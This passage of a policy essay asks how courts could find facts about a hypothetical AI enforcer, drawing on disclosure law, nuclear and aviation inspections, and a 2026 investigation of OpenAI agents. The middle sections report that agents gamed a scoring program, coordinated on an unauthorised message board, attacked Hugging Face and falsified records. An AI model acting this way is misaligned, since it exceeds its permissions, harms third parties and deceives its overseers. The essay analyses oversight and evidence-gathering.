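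Critics have objected to the rule for opposite reasons. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports concerns that it could make surveillance footage and location data harder to use, and that the cost of technical experts would favour richer parties. Others think the rule is too narrow. For example, a rule limited to AI might not cover a conventional accounting program such as Horizon, even if it had many bugs.

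A rule like this would still help the gate judges, because the enforcer's operator would have to show that the software could tell captivity from quarantine before the judges could consider its finding. That would expose a detector that nobody had tested on quarantines. However, the expert would probably come from the software's developer, as the Post Office's expert came from Fujitsu.

### When AI selects and describes the evidence

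Prosecutors increasingly have more material than people can read. According to the Home Office's July 2026 press release *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, an average fraud case contains over four million documents. Police officers must currently summarise every file that could be relevant. The British government plans to change the law so that police can use AI to find and sort this material. It is also funding trials of tools that write the summaries, and hopes to extend them to all police forces in 2027.

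Software that searches every document could improve disclosure by finding evidence in documents that a tired officer skims or never reaches. But the software has to be able to identify what would help the defence. *Disclosure's Black Box*, published on Mondaq, gives the example of a system searching five million documents for evidence that someone knew about a fraud. It might find every email containing "fraud" or "scheme" but overlook an ordinary message whose importance depends on the rest of the case. A defence lawyer can ask an officer why he set a document aside, but a system's choice may depend partly on its training, which the developer may keep secret and the prosecutor may not understand.

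An AI-written summary can also introduce facts that are not in the evidence. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution* describes asking two chatbots to draft charging memos from a news report about shots fired at a sheriff's deputy. The essay warns that they may recommend different charges and that each will probably invent facts, such as body camera footage when there was only a dashboard camera. The news report also wrongly said that bullets had hit the deputy's car, so even a faithful summary would have repeated that mistake.

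Some American police officers now use AI to draft their reports from body-camera recordings. California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires a police report to state if AI wrote any part of it and the officer to sign that the facts are true. Police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it used. A defence lawyer can use these records to see whether a damaging phrase came from the officer or the AI.

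Keeping the first draft preserves evidence about the summary, but a lawyer also needs the recording to find out what the software left out. In the gate case, the judges might learn from the first draft that the enforcer had changed "turned back" to "prevented", but they would still need the footage to decide which was accurate.

### Two million items

A full disclosure duty would give the settlement's council the enforcer's entire log of two million items. Nobody on the council could read it all before the hearing, but it could still be useful if they could search it. Suppose 20 clips show residents leaving freely, and the council has a search tool that finds 95% of such clips and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The tool would return 19 of the 20 clips, along with about 20,000 irrelevant ones. At ten seconds each, one person could check them all in about 56 hours.

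The tool would need to catch things the enforcer misses, and the council would have to know what to search for. A search for people at the gate would miss an order for fever medicine that pointed to a quarantine.

The judges could instead limit the duty to items that might help the council, but the enforcer would then decide which items qualified. If it had mistaken a quarantine for captivity, it would classify footage of guards checking temperatures as evidence against the council, or as irrelevant, and leave it out in good faith. Requiring a summary of the whole log would have the same weakness. An entry such as "gate footage, Tuesday, no incident" would give the council no reason to open the clip, so the judges would again depend on the enforcer's description of its own evidence.

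The Horizon case suggests that disclosure should start with a smaller set of records. The transaction data covered every sale at every branch, but defendants could have learned from the fault records what could go wrong and where to look. The equivalent for the gates would be the enforcer's list of known errors, its alarm thresholds, its test results, and any changes that people or software had made to the log. If a council learned from the error list that the software sometimes counted health checks as detentions, it could search the footage for health checks. The duty to disclose would also have to apply to the software's developer, since the operator might not hold these records.

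The operator might reply that publishing its alarm thresholds would teach real captors how to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, and the judges could address it by letting the council's lawyers and technical adviser see the thresholds in confidence. But the judges, rather than the operator, should decide what is too sensitive to disclose. The Post Office's disclosure officer labelled a document sensitive because it might help the defence.

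Disclosure also can't produce a fault record that nobody made. Many of Fujitsu's records began when a subpostmaster phoned the helpline, whose staff had to make a record even when they blamed the caller. Residents of the settlement would need a similar way to report that the enforcer had misread an event, and someone other than the enforcer's operator would need to keep the reports.

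## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July and August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, working out how its AI agents had come to attack another company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their inquiry. There was far too much material for people to read, whereas lawyers in the Horizon litigation could eventually read the fault records themselves. OpenAI supplied both the records and the AI model that read most of them. The inquiry is probably the closest real case to the gate judges' situation, because the investigators had to judge what AI systems had done from evidence that AI systems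 had handled.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one particular flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Their goal was to trick the program that would score them. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly for clues about how that program worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an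 unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI noticed and what it put in scope

The first warning was an outage on 4 July, before the test began, when agents used the software store so heavily that it failed. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. Agents had already gained administrator access to the store in late June. According to a New York Times story in The Indian Express, agents hacked through several systems over two months before anyone realised what they were doing.

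The investigators found no agent that reported the attack to a person. They searched about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. The agents in this case did not report each other's misconduct, although the designers of an enforcer may hope that copies of the system would.

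OpenAI then limited the outside investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The period began when, according to OpenAI, an agent first gained administrator access, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not check whether the start date was right. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own computers after 13 July, but the investigation's scope excluded both.

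The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed earlier for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators concluded that it had, since impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But they could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another so readily, but the investigators could not pursue this further. Their answers could therefore give a lopsided picture of the causes even if they were all correct.

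### Gaps in the records

OpenAI replaced the faulty software store with a fresh copy on 6 July. It told the investigators that the replacement had erased every message on an earlier board. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and otherwise had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing. The repair was reasonable, but it destroyed evidence, as a retention rule can at the gates.

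Later records also had gaps. The agents' software environments sometimes reset, which wiped part of a transcript, and some transcripts stopped early. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over the computers that ran the message board, so they could have changed old messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators thought this unlikely because every attempt they found had failed, but they had no transcripts from those last days. Agents had also falsified entries, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts.

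The investigators also could not query the research model that made up most of the group, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. A transcript records what an agent did once. To find out why, researchers would normally run the model again with one condition changed, such as giving it a task it could solve. The conclusion that impossible tasks contributed to the attack is therefore based on reading what the agents wrote and was not tested by experiment.

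### How a wider set of transcripts changed the account

OpenAI first offered two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice.

| Visit | Main records | State of the inquiry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board | Better understanding of the agents' reasoning, but great uncertainty about how well they had coordinated |
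| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set | A detailed account of the agents' joint projects |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". To check how much this search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify the writers of only three. Because the sample was so small, the true share of attack messages they could trace might have been anywhere from about 4% to nearly half. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

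About 70% of the activity was therefore missing. The investigators found this out by comparing the 285 transcripts with the message board, which OpenAI had supplied in nearly complete form. Reading the transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the gap, because a collection of records doesn't show how many others exist.

They had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantial time, but changed its mind after the tests showed how large the gap was. The new search collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July for the two models that mentioned the board. This rule was simple enough for an outsider to understand and test, whereas a search for signs of intrusion depends much more on what the searcher already believes happened.

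From the larger set, the investigators learned that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in messages, was part of an agent's name. They had taken it for a stage in some project. That agent had given hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators also learned only on this visit that agents had falsified entries. Cotra told the New York Times that their view had "changed in big ways", and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day at OpenAI. They would have missed these findings if they had stopped after the two days first offered.

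### A participant as the analyst

Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. If the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading all 1,300 transcripts at 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators gave most of this reading to "analysis agents" running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack used. Many of these analysis agents managed others, so a finding might pass through several summaries before a person saw it. The work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off safety filters that had interfered with their work. The investigators took no other payment, but they could not have read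 the company's evidence in the time they had without its help.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but a snippet of reasoning or a coded message was hard to interpret without its context. They admit that they had to defer substantially to the agents. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt describing the output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

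The summaries also tended to take the studied agent's point of view. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear in its report that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the behaviour, it suggested that the first might have made it sound too concerning, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. The second analysis agent had the same leaning as the first and moved the account further from the truth, as one would expect when two checkers' errors are correlated.

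Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies by their analysis agents, but were not confident that they would have caught one. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the researchers worried that reading about that cooperation might make it more likely to do the same again. The gate judges would be in a similar position if they asked a copy of the enforcer to summarise the log.

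These doubts affect some findings more than others. If an analysis agent reports an attack, it can point to the passage for a person to read. But the investigators' conclusion that agents only rarely seemed to think about hiding from people depends largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts and reported very few examples. If the model read the transcripts charitably, it would have reported few examples even if there were many. The investigators say that stronger examples may exist.

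The figures for the agents' motives are also uncertain. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, the analysis classified 97 as interested in accessing the scoring program or information about it. The investigators had little time to check these classifications, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact number.

### Checks that worked

The most useful check compared messages on the board with the agents' transcripts. During the third visit, the investigators again took 100 random messages, excluding files, and had an analysis agent search for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93. For another six, it found the agent responsible but not the action, mostly because that part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the remaining message. This result gives 95% confidence that agents outside the set wrote less than about 5%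 of the messages. Allowing for the missing parts, the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of activity on the board.

An unreliable AI system did the searching, but its reliability matters less for this task. A person can check any match it claims by comparing the passage with the message. If it misses a match, the transcripts look less complete than they are, which makes the investigators too cautious.

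The check covers only messages on that board. Agents also shared files through outside services and used other parts of the software store. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the store. The investigators found this figure plausible but did not examine it carefully.

The investigators also needed to know the order of events. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they removed about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though one was off by about nine hours. Known times tended to come in clusters,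 so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are over long stretches without any.

As a further check, the investigators asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times they already knew matched OpenAI's to within a few seconds, and the ten they had estimated matched to within a few minutes. The comparison was not fully independent because OpenAI supplied the correct times, but an invented time would have had to fit the clocks that appeared in many separate transcripts.

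The gate judges could use the first check if they had a record of events that the enforcer had not selected. They might pick 100 departures at random from the settlement's paper register and look for each one in the enforcer's evidence. If many were missing, they would know that the evidence was incomplete before they learned what it left out.

### The critics and the case for early access

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, criticized the investigation, though Redwood's chief scientist took part in it. He told the New York Times that it covered only a small part of what had happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's own computers is probably more important for understanding how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now at the AI Now Institute,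 a policy research group, compared AI companies with the nuclear and aviation industries, where outsiders can examine systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect.

The scope also excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. That omission has looked more serious since November, when ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California was suing OpenAI and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the August investigation gives no basis for confirming or rejecting it.

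OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 extracts from agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 in the original words, and they paraphrased others. They were free to describe the general terms of their work, and they state at the top of the report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, but at least the assurance comes from the investigators rather than from OpenAI.

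OpenAI's comments also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their substantive claims. Their disclosure is useful because readers could not have detected this influence from the text. It also shows that an investigator who receives no fee can still depend on the company's goodwill for the next investigation.

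Before these criticisms appeared, the investigators had stressed the value of early access in their report. They arrived while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. OpenAI's staff answered their questions and collected data on request, and the company eventually shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent. No law required OpenAI to let them in, and without them the public would have had only OpenAI's own, less detailed report on the agents' conduct. That is a good reason to welcome voluntary access, though it doesn't answer Shlegeris's objection that the company chose which part of the incident to show.

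### A separate review with deeper access

METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile tried a different arrangement, which they disclosed in October. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, each organization sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how it monitors its AI systems. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, where the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

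OpenAI received a 61-page report. The two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future. The reviewers had deeper access than the Hugging Face investigators, but the public learned less about what the reviewers saw.

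### Firings and new terms

In the autumn OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email.

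In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns". It has not published details, so outsiders can't tell whether its account is right. Whatever the reason for the firings, employees who fear for their jobs may be less open in future investigations. In this one, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the datasets together.

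In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms and concludes that they fall well short of the promise. In the first phase, METR may set its own priorities only within OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

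Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. None of the evaluators has access to the messaging system employees use to talk to one another. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, another of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

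Disclosure rules have improved since the summer review, at least for Apollo. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders could see | What they could publish |
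|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Records of the attack that OpenAI supplied; interviews with staff | A long report, with a statement on whether the redactions mattered |
| Review disclosed in October | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no independent right to disclose redactions |
| Apollo's pilot | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them |

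Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that information is missing, but the rule would be a serious problem for a court because a judge would need to hear from the employee.

### How far the case carries over

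Unlike judges, the investigators could ask OpenAI for records but not order it to produce them. They had no dispute to settle, and nobody argued for a competing account of the evidence. A court that could order production might have obtained the full set of transcripts sooner, although OpenAI said that collecting them was slow. An order would not have recovered the messages OpenAI erased on 6 July.

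The agents were not enforcers either, since they had no rules to uphold and no seizure to defend. People at OpenAI chose which records the investigators saw. In the gate case, the enforcer would choose the records and write the summary, so the judges would start out in a worse position in that respect.

The falsified entries are relevant because the agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. An enforcer that seeks its judges' approval would have a similar reason to alter its records. But the agents rarely seemed to have human readers in mind, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of what an enforcer would do before a human panel.

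In other ways the investigators were lucky. OpenAI confirmed their finding that the first set of transcripts was badly incomplete and then supplied a better one, which an operator with a contract at risk might not do. They also had some evidence from the victim, Hugging Face, which published its own timeline. Its date for shutting the agents out matched the transcripts. By the test set out earlier, the investigators depended on OpenAI partly for evidence of what happened at Hugging Face and almost entirely for evidence of what the agents had said and done among themselves.

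Nobody can measure the accuracy of the final account as an experimenter would, because there is no known correct account of the incident to compare it with. The changes between visits show that the earlier accounts were incomplete, but not how much of the last one is still wrong.

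## How a court can find facts for itself

A legislature could give a court that reviews an AI enforcer the powers that the outside investigators at OpenAI lacked, such as the power to order records, search computers and summon staff. To learn of events the enforcer did not detect, the court would need sensors that the enforcer does not run, and witnesses who can reach the court safely. Someone other than the enforcer would have to hold the records from the moment a sensor makes them. The court would also need the right to choose which items to examine, and staff who can write their own summary. Nuclear inspectors, accident investigators and some criminal courts have used versions of these powers for decades, with mixed results.

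### Finding what the enforcer did not detect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991, its inspectors mostly visited sites a country had declared and compared the material there with the country's own accounts. In November 1990, they confirmed that all of Iraq's declared reactor fuel was present. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA had inspected regularly, but in buildings its inspectors had not seen.

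The earlier inspections were accurate, but they could only show whether declared material was missing. Likewise, if the gate judges checked every item in the enforcer's log and found each one true, they still would not know whether the log had left anything out.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted an Additional Protocol, under which a country must declare more of its nuclear work and let inspectors visit other places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloths and test the cloths for uranium particles, which are hard to clean away. This lets them collect evidence themselves instead of relying on what the country prepares for them. The Protocol binds only the countries that accept it, which now number more than 140.

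Wide access helped the inspectors when they returned to Iraq. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, contrary to American claims, and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. Searches after the war supported the first finding, but the United States and its allies had invaded within two weeks of the report. A court that can order the return of the gates has more control than the inspectors had over what happens after it finds the facts.

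Even an honest organisation may give inspectors an incomplete list. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that auditors at the US Department of Agriculture identified 82 uses of AI, 73 of which were missing from the department's cybersecurity tracking system.

At the gates, the court could put its own camera on the road outside and send a clerk to question a random sample of residents in private. If the settlement has 2,000 residents and guards turned back 5% of them, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including someone who was turned back. The clerk might then learn of an event that no sensor registered. But a frightened resident may deny that anything happened, so the court would have to offer witnesses somewhere safe to go.

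Bollinger and colleagues look for evidence about AI systems in sources that developers do not control. One of their priorities is the AI conversations that users publish, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has used to document hundreds of incidents. Another is traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. Less of this evidence is available when a system runs on its owner's computers, as an enforcer might for security reasons. The court would then need the law to require a monitoring point that the operator cannot switch off.

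The target of an AI system's actions may also have good records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's own forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI did not produce that evidence and could not have withheld it. The settlement's council could supply similar evidence if it kept its own cameras running. The framework's rules would have to forbid the enforcer from seizing or disabling them when it takes the gates.

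### Keeping records out of the enforcer's hands

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transportation accidents, including plane crashes. Airliners carry recorders that run whether or not anyone expects a dispute, and after a crash the NTSB reads them in its own laboratory. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975. The department includes the agency that regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, and that agency's own mistakes may have contributed to a crash.

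In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours, and it had recorded over the accident before anyone stopped it. Factory staff had removed and refitted the panel, but Boeing could find no record of that work. The NTSB still established that four bolts had been missing, because the panel lacked the damage that bolts would have caused when it moved. A factory photograph also showed the panel in place with no bolts in the visible positions.

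A family that turns back at a gate leaves few physical traces, so the court would depend more on recordings. It could require each camera to send its footage straight to an archive that neither the enforcer nor its operator controls. A cheaper method is to send the archive only a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone later changes the file, its hash will almost certainly no longer match the archived one. But a hash can't restore a deleted file or show that the camera's clock was right.

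METR argued in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that the tools for observing them should therefore be treated as security-critical infrastructure. For the gates, this would mean that the enforcer could add footage to the archive but could not change or delete footage already there, or interrupt the other cameras.

The IAEA's experience in Iran shows why it matters who holds the recordings. From February 2021, Iran let some of the agency's cameras keep running but held the recordings itself. In June 2022 it removed many of the cameras. The agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. New cameras could not have filled the gap in the old recordings.

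### Choosing which items to examine

If the enforcer has misdescribed 1% of the items in its log, a court that draws 300 items at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one misdescribed item, because the chance that all 300 are accurate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The size of the log makes almost no difference, so a sample of 300 works as well for a log of 20 million items as for one of two million.

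The court must also recognise a misdescribed item when it sees one. If the clerk notices only half of them, for instance because much of the footage is ambiguous, the chance of finding one falls to 78%. The clerk would need to check about 600 items to bring it back to 95%.

If a court finds a few false items in a sample, it can only roughly estimate how many the whole log contains. If three of the 300 sampled items were false, the court's best estimate would be 1% of the log, but the true share could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. In a log of two million items, that is between about 4,000 and 58,000 false ones. The court would need a larger sample to narrow the range.

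Random sampling works best against widespread errors. If a log has N items and d of them are false, the number that the court must draw for a 95% chance of including at least one is approximately

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/d))

For the two million items in the enforcer's log, this gives:

| False items in the log | Items the court must draw | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 300 | 50 minutes |
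| 2,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 200 | 29,700 | 83 hours |
| 20 | 278,000 | 770 hours |
| 1 | 1,900,000 | 5,300 hours |

IAEA inspectors use a formula of this kind to decide how many containers of nuclear material to measure. They set d to the number of containers that a country would have to falsify to hide enough material for a bomb. This works if that number is large. But in the gate case, a single false item, such as a misdated clip that seems to show guards turning a family back, could decide the ruling. The court should therefore open every item the enforcer's case depends on and randomly sample the rest.

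The right to choose also lets the court search where errors would matter most. Suppose the gate cameras produced 4,000 of the two million items in the disputed week, and 20 of those show residents leaving freely. A random sample of 300 from the whole log would almost certainly miss all 20, but the same size sample from the 4,000 would have a 79% chance of including at least one. A clerk could also view all 4,000 in about 11 hours. The court should define this group by camera and time, because the enforcer may have labelled the important clips as something else. It should also draw its random numbers only after the archive has fixed the contents of the log, so that nobody can alter the chosen items beforehand.

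None of this can reveal an event that no sensor recorded, such as the threat made in the kitchen.

### Staff who write their own account

Of all judges, French examining magistrates probably come closest to finding facts for themselves. In serious or complex criminal cases, an examining magistrate questions witnesses, orders searches and appoints experts, and must look for evidence both for and against the suspect. Other judges then conduct the trial.

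These powers did not prevent the Outreau affair. From 2001 an examining magistrate in northern France built a case against 17 people for sexually abusing children. By the end of 2005, courts had acquitted 13 of them, some after years in prison awaiting trial. The main adult accuser, herself a defendant, had admitted in court that she had lied about many of the others. The magistrate had been free to look for contrary evidence, but relied heavily on a few accusers whose stories seemed to support one another. Damaska saw this danger in a judge who forms a theory early and then gathers the evidence. Germany abolished its examining magistrates in 1975 and Italy in 1989, leaving investigation mainly to prosecutors and police.

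American federal judges can appoint their own expert witnesses but rarely do. In a 1993 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one in five of the trial judges who responded had ever appointed one. The judges who had done so said that the outcome nearly always agreed with the expert's advice. The experts may usually have been right, but the finding also suggests that judges may come to depend on the experts they appoint. The gate court should therefore let the council and the enforcer's operator question the court's investigators, and require the investigators to identify the evidence for each statement in their summary.

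The court's staff would also need help from people who understand the enforcer. The NTSB needs similar help with aircraft, so it lets manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers to its investigations. It excludes their lawyers and insurers, and its own staff write the analysis. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999) warned that companies facing lawsuits over a crash have a conflict of interest when they take part. At the gates, the developer's engineers could explain what an alarm means, and the court's staff would then decide whether the alarm was right.

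The NTSB cannot order anyone to act on its findings. In July 2026, its head was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over safety reforms (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). Companies cooperate in part because the NTSB lacks this power and because a law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. A court that can reverse a seizure will face more resistance from the enforcer's operator, so it has a greater need for the power to compel evidence.

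### Proposals and powers for AI incidents

SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* notes that AI companies still largely manage the investigation of their own breaches. Fortune (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation the way OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation. Fortune called for a regulator that could compel companies to turn over evidence.

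On 28 July 2026, two days before its staff first went to OpenAI, METR published a proposal for voluntary investigations. Independent researchers would lead inquiries into the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model differed. The investigators at OpenAI had only part of this access.

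Access to the model matters because a harmful action may have an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that catching an AI system in a bad action does not show that it meant harm, and that closer study has mostly found benign explanations. A court could run a copy of the enforcer on staged settlements, some under quarantine and some holding captives, and change one detail at a time. If the copy seized the gates whenever guards checked temperatures, the court would have evidence, independent of the log, that the detector was faulty.

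#### Bills in the US Congress

Two American bills would create investigation boards. Senator Edward Markey's bill would create a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with power to subpoena evidence and a duty to publish its findings. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. On 18 November 2026 two members of the House introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, a majority of that board would have to vote for each investigation, and the board would have no enforcement powers. A board inside a government agency would be a weak check on an AI enforcer run by the same government.

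Other bills focus on what companies must report. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill on reporting dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The under secretary would also license independent organisations to check the largest developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk".

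The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Under a reporting duty, a regulator learns only of incidents that fit the law's definition and that the company notices.

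Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. The reporting and investigation bills were apparently all still pending in late November, and each will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Congress can also investigate without a new law. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due by 1 October. A company can decide how fully to answer such a letter, but a committee with subpoena power can demand the documents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that Democrats have won both chambers and that incoming committee chairs have promised many investigations of technology companies.

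#### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act already goes further. It lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU market, it can evaluate a model itself. For the evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

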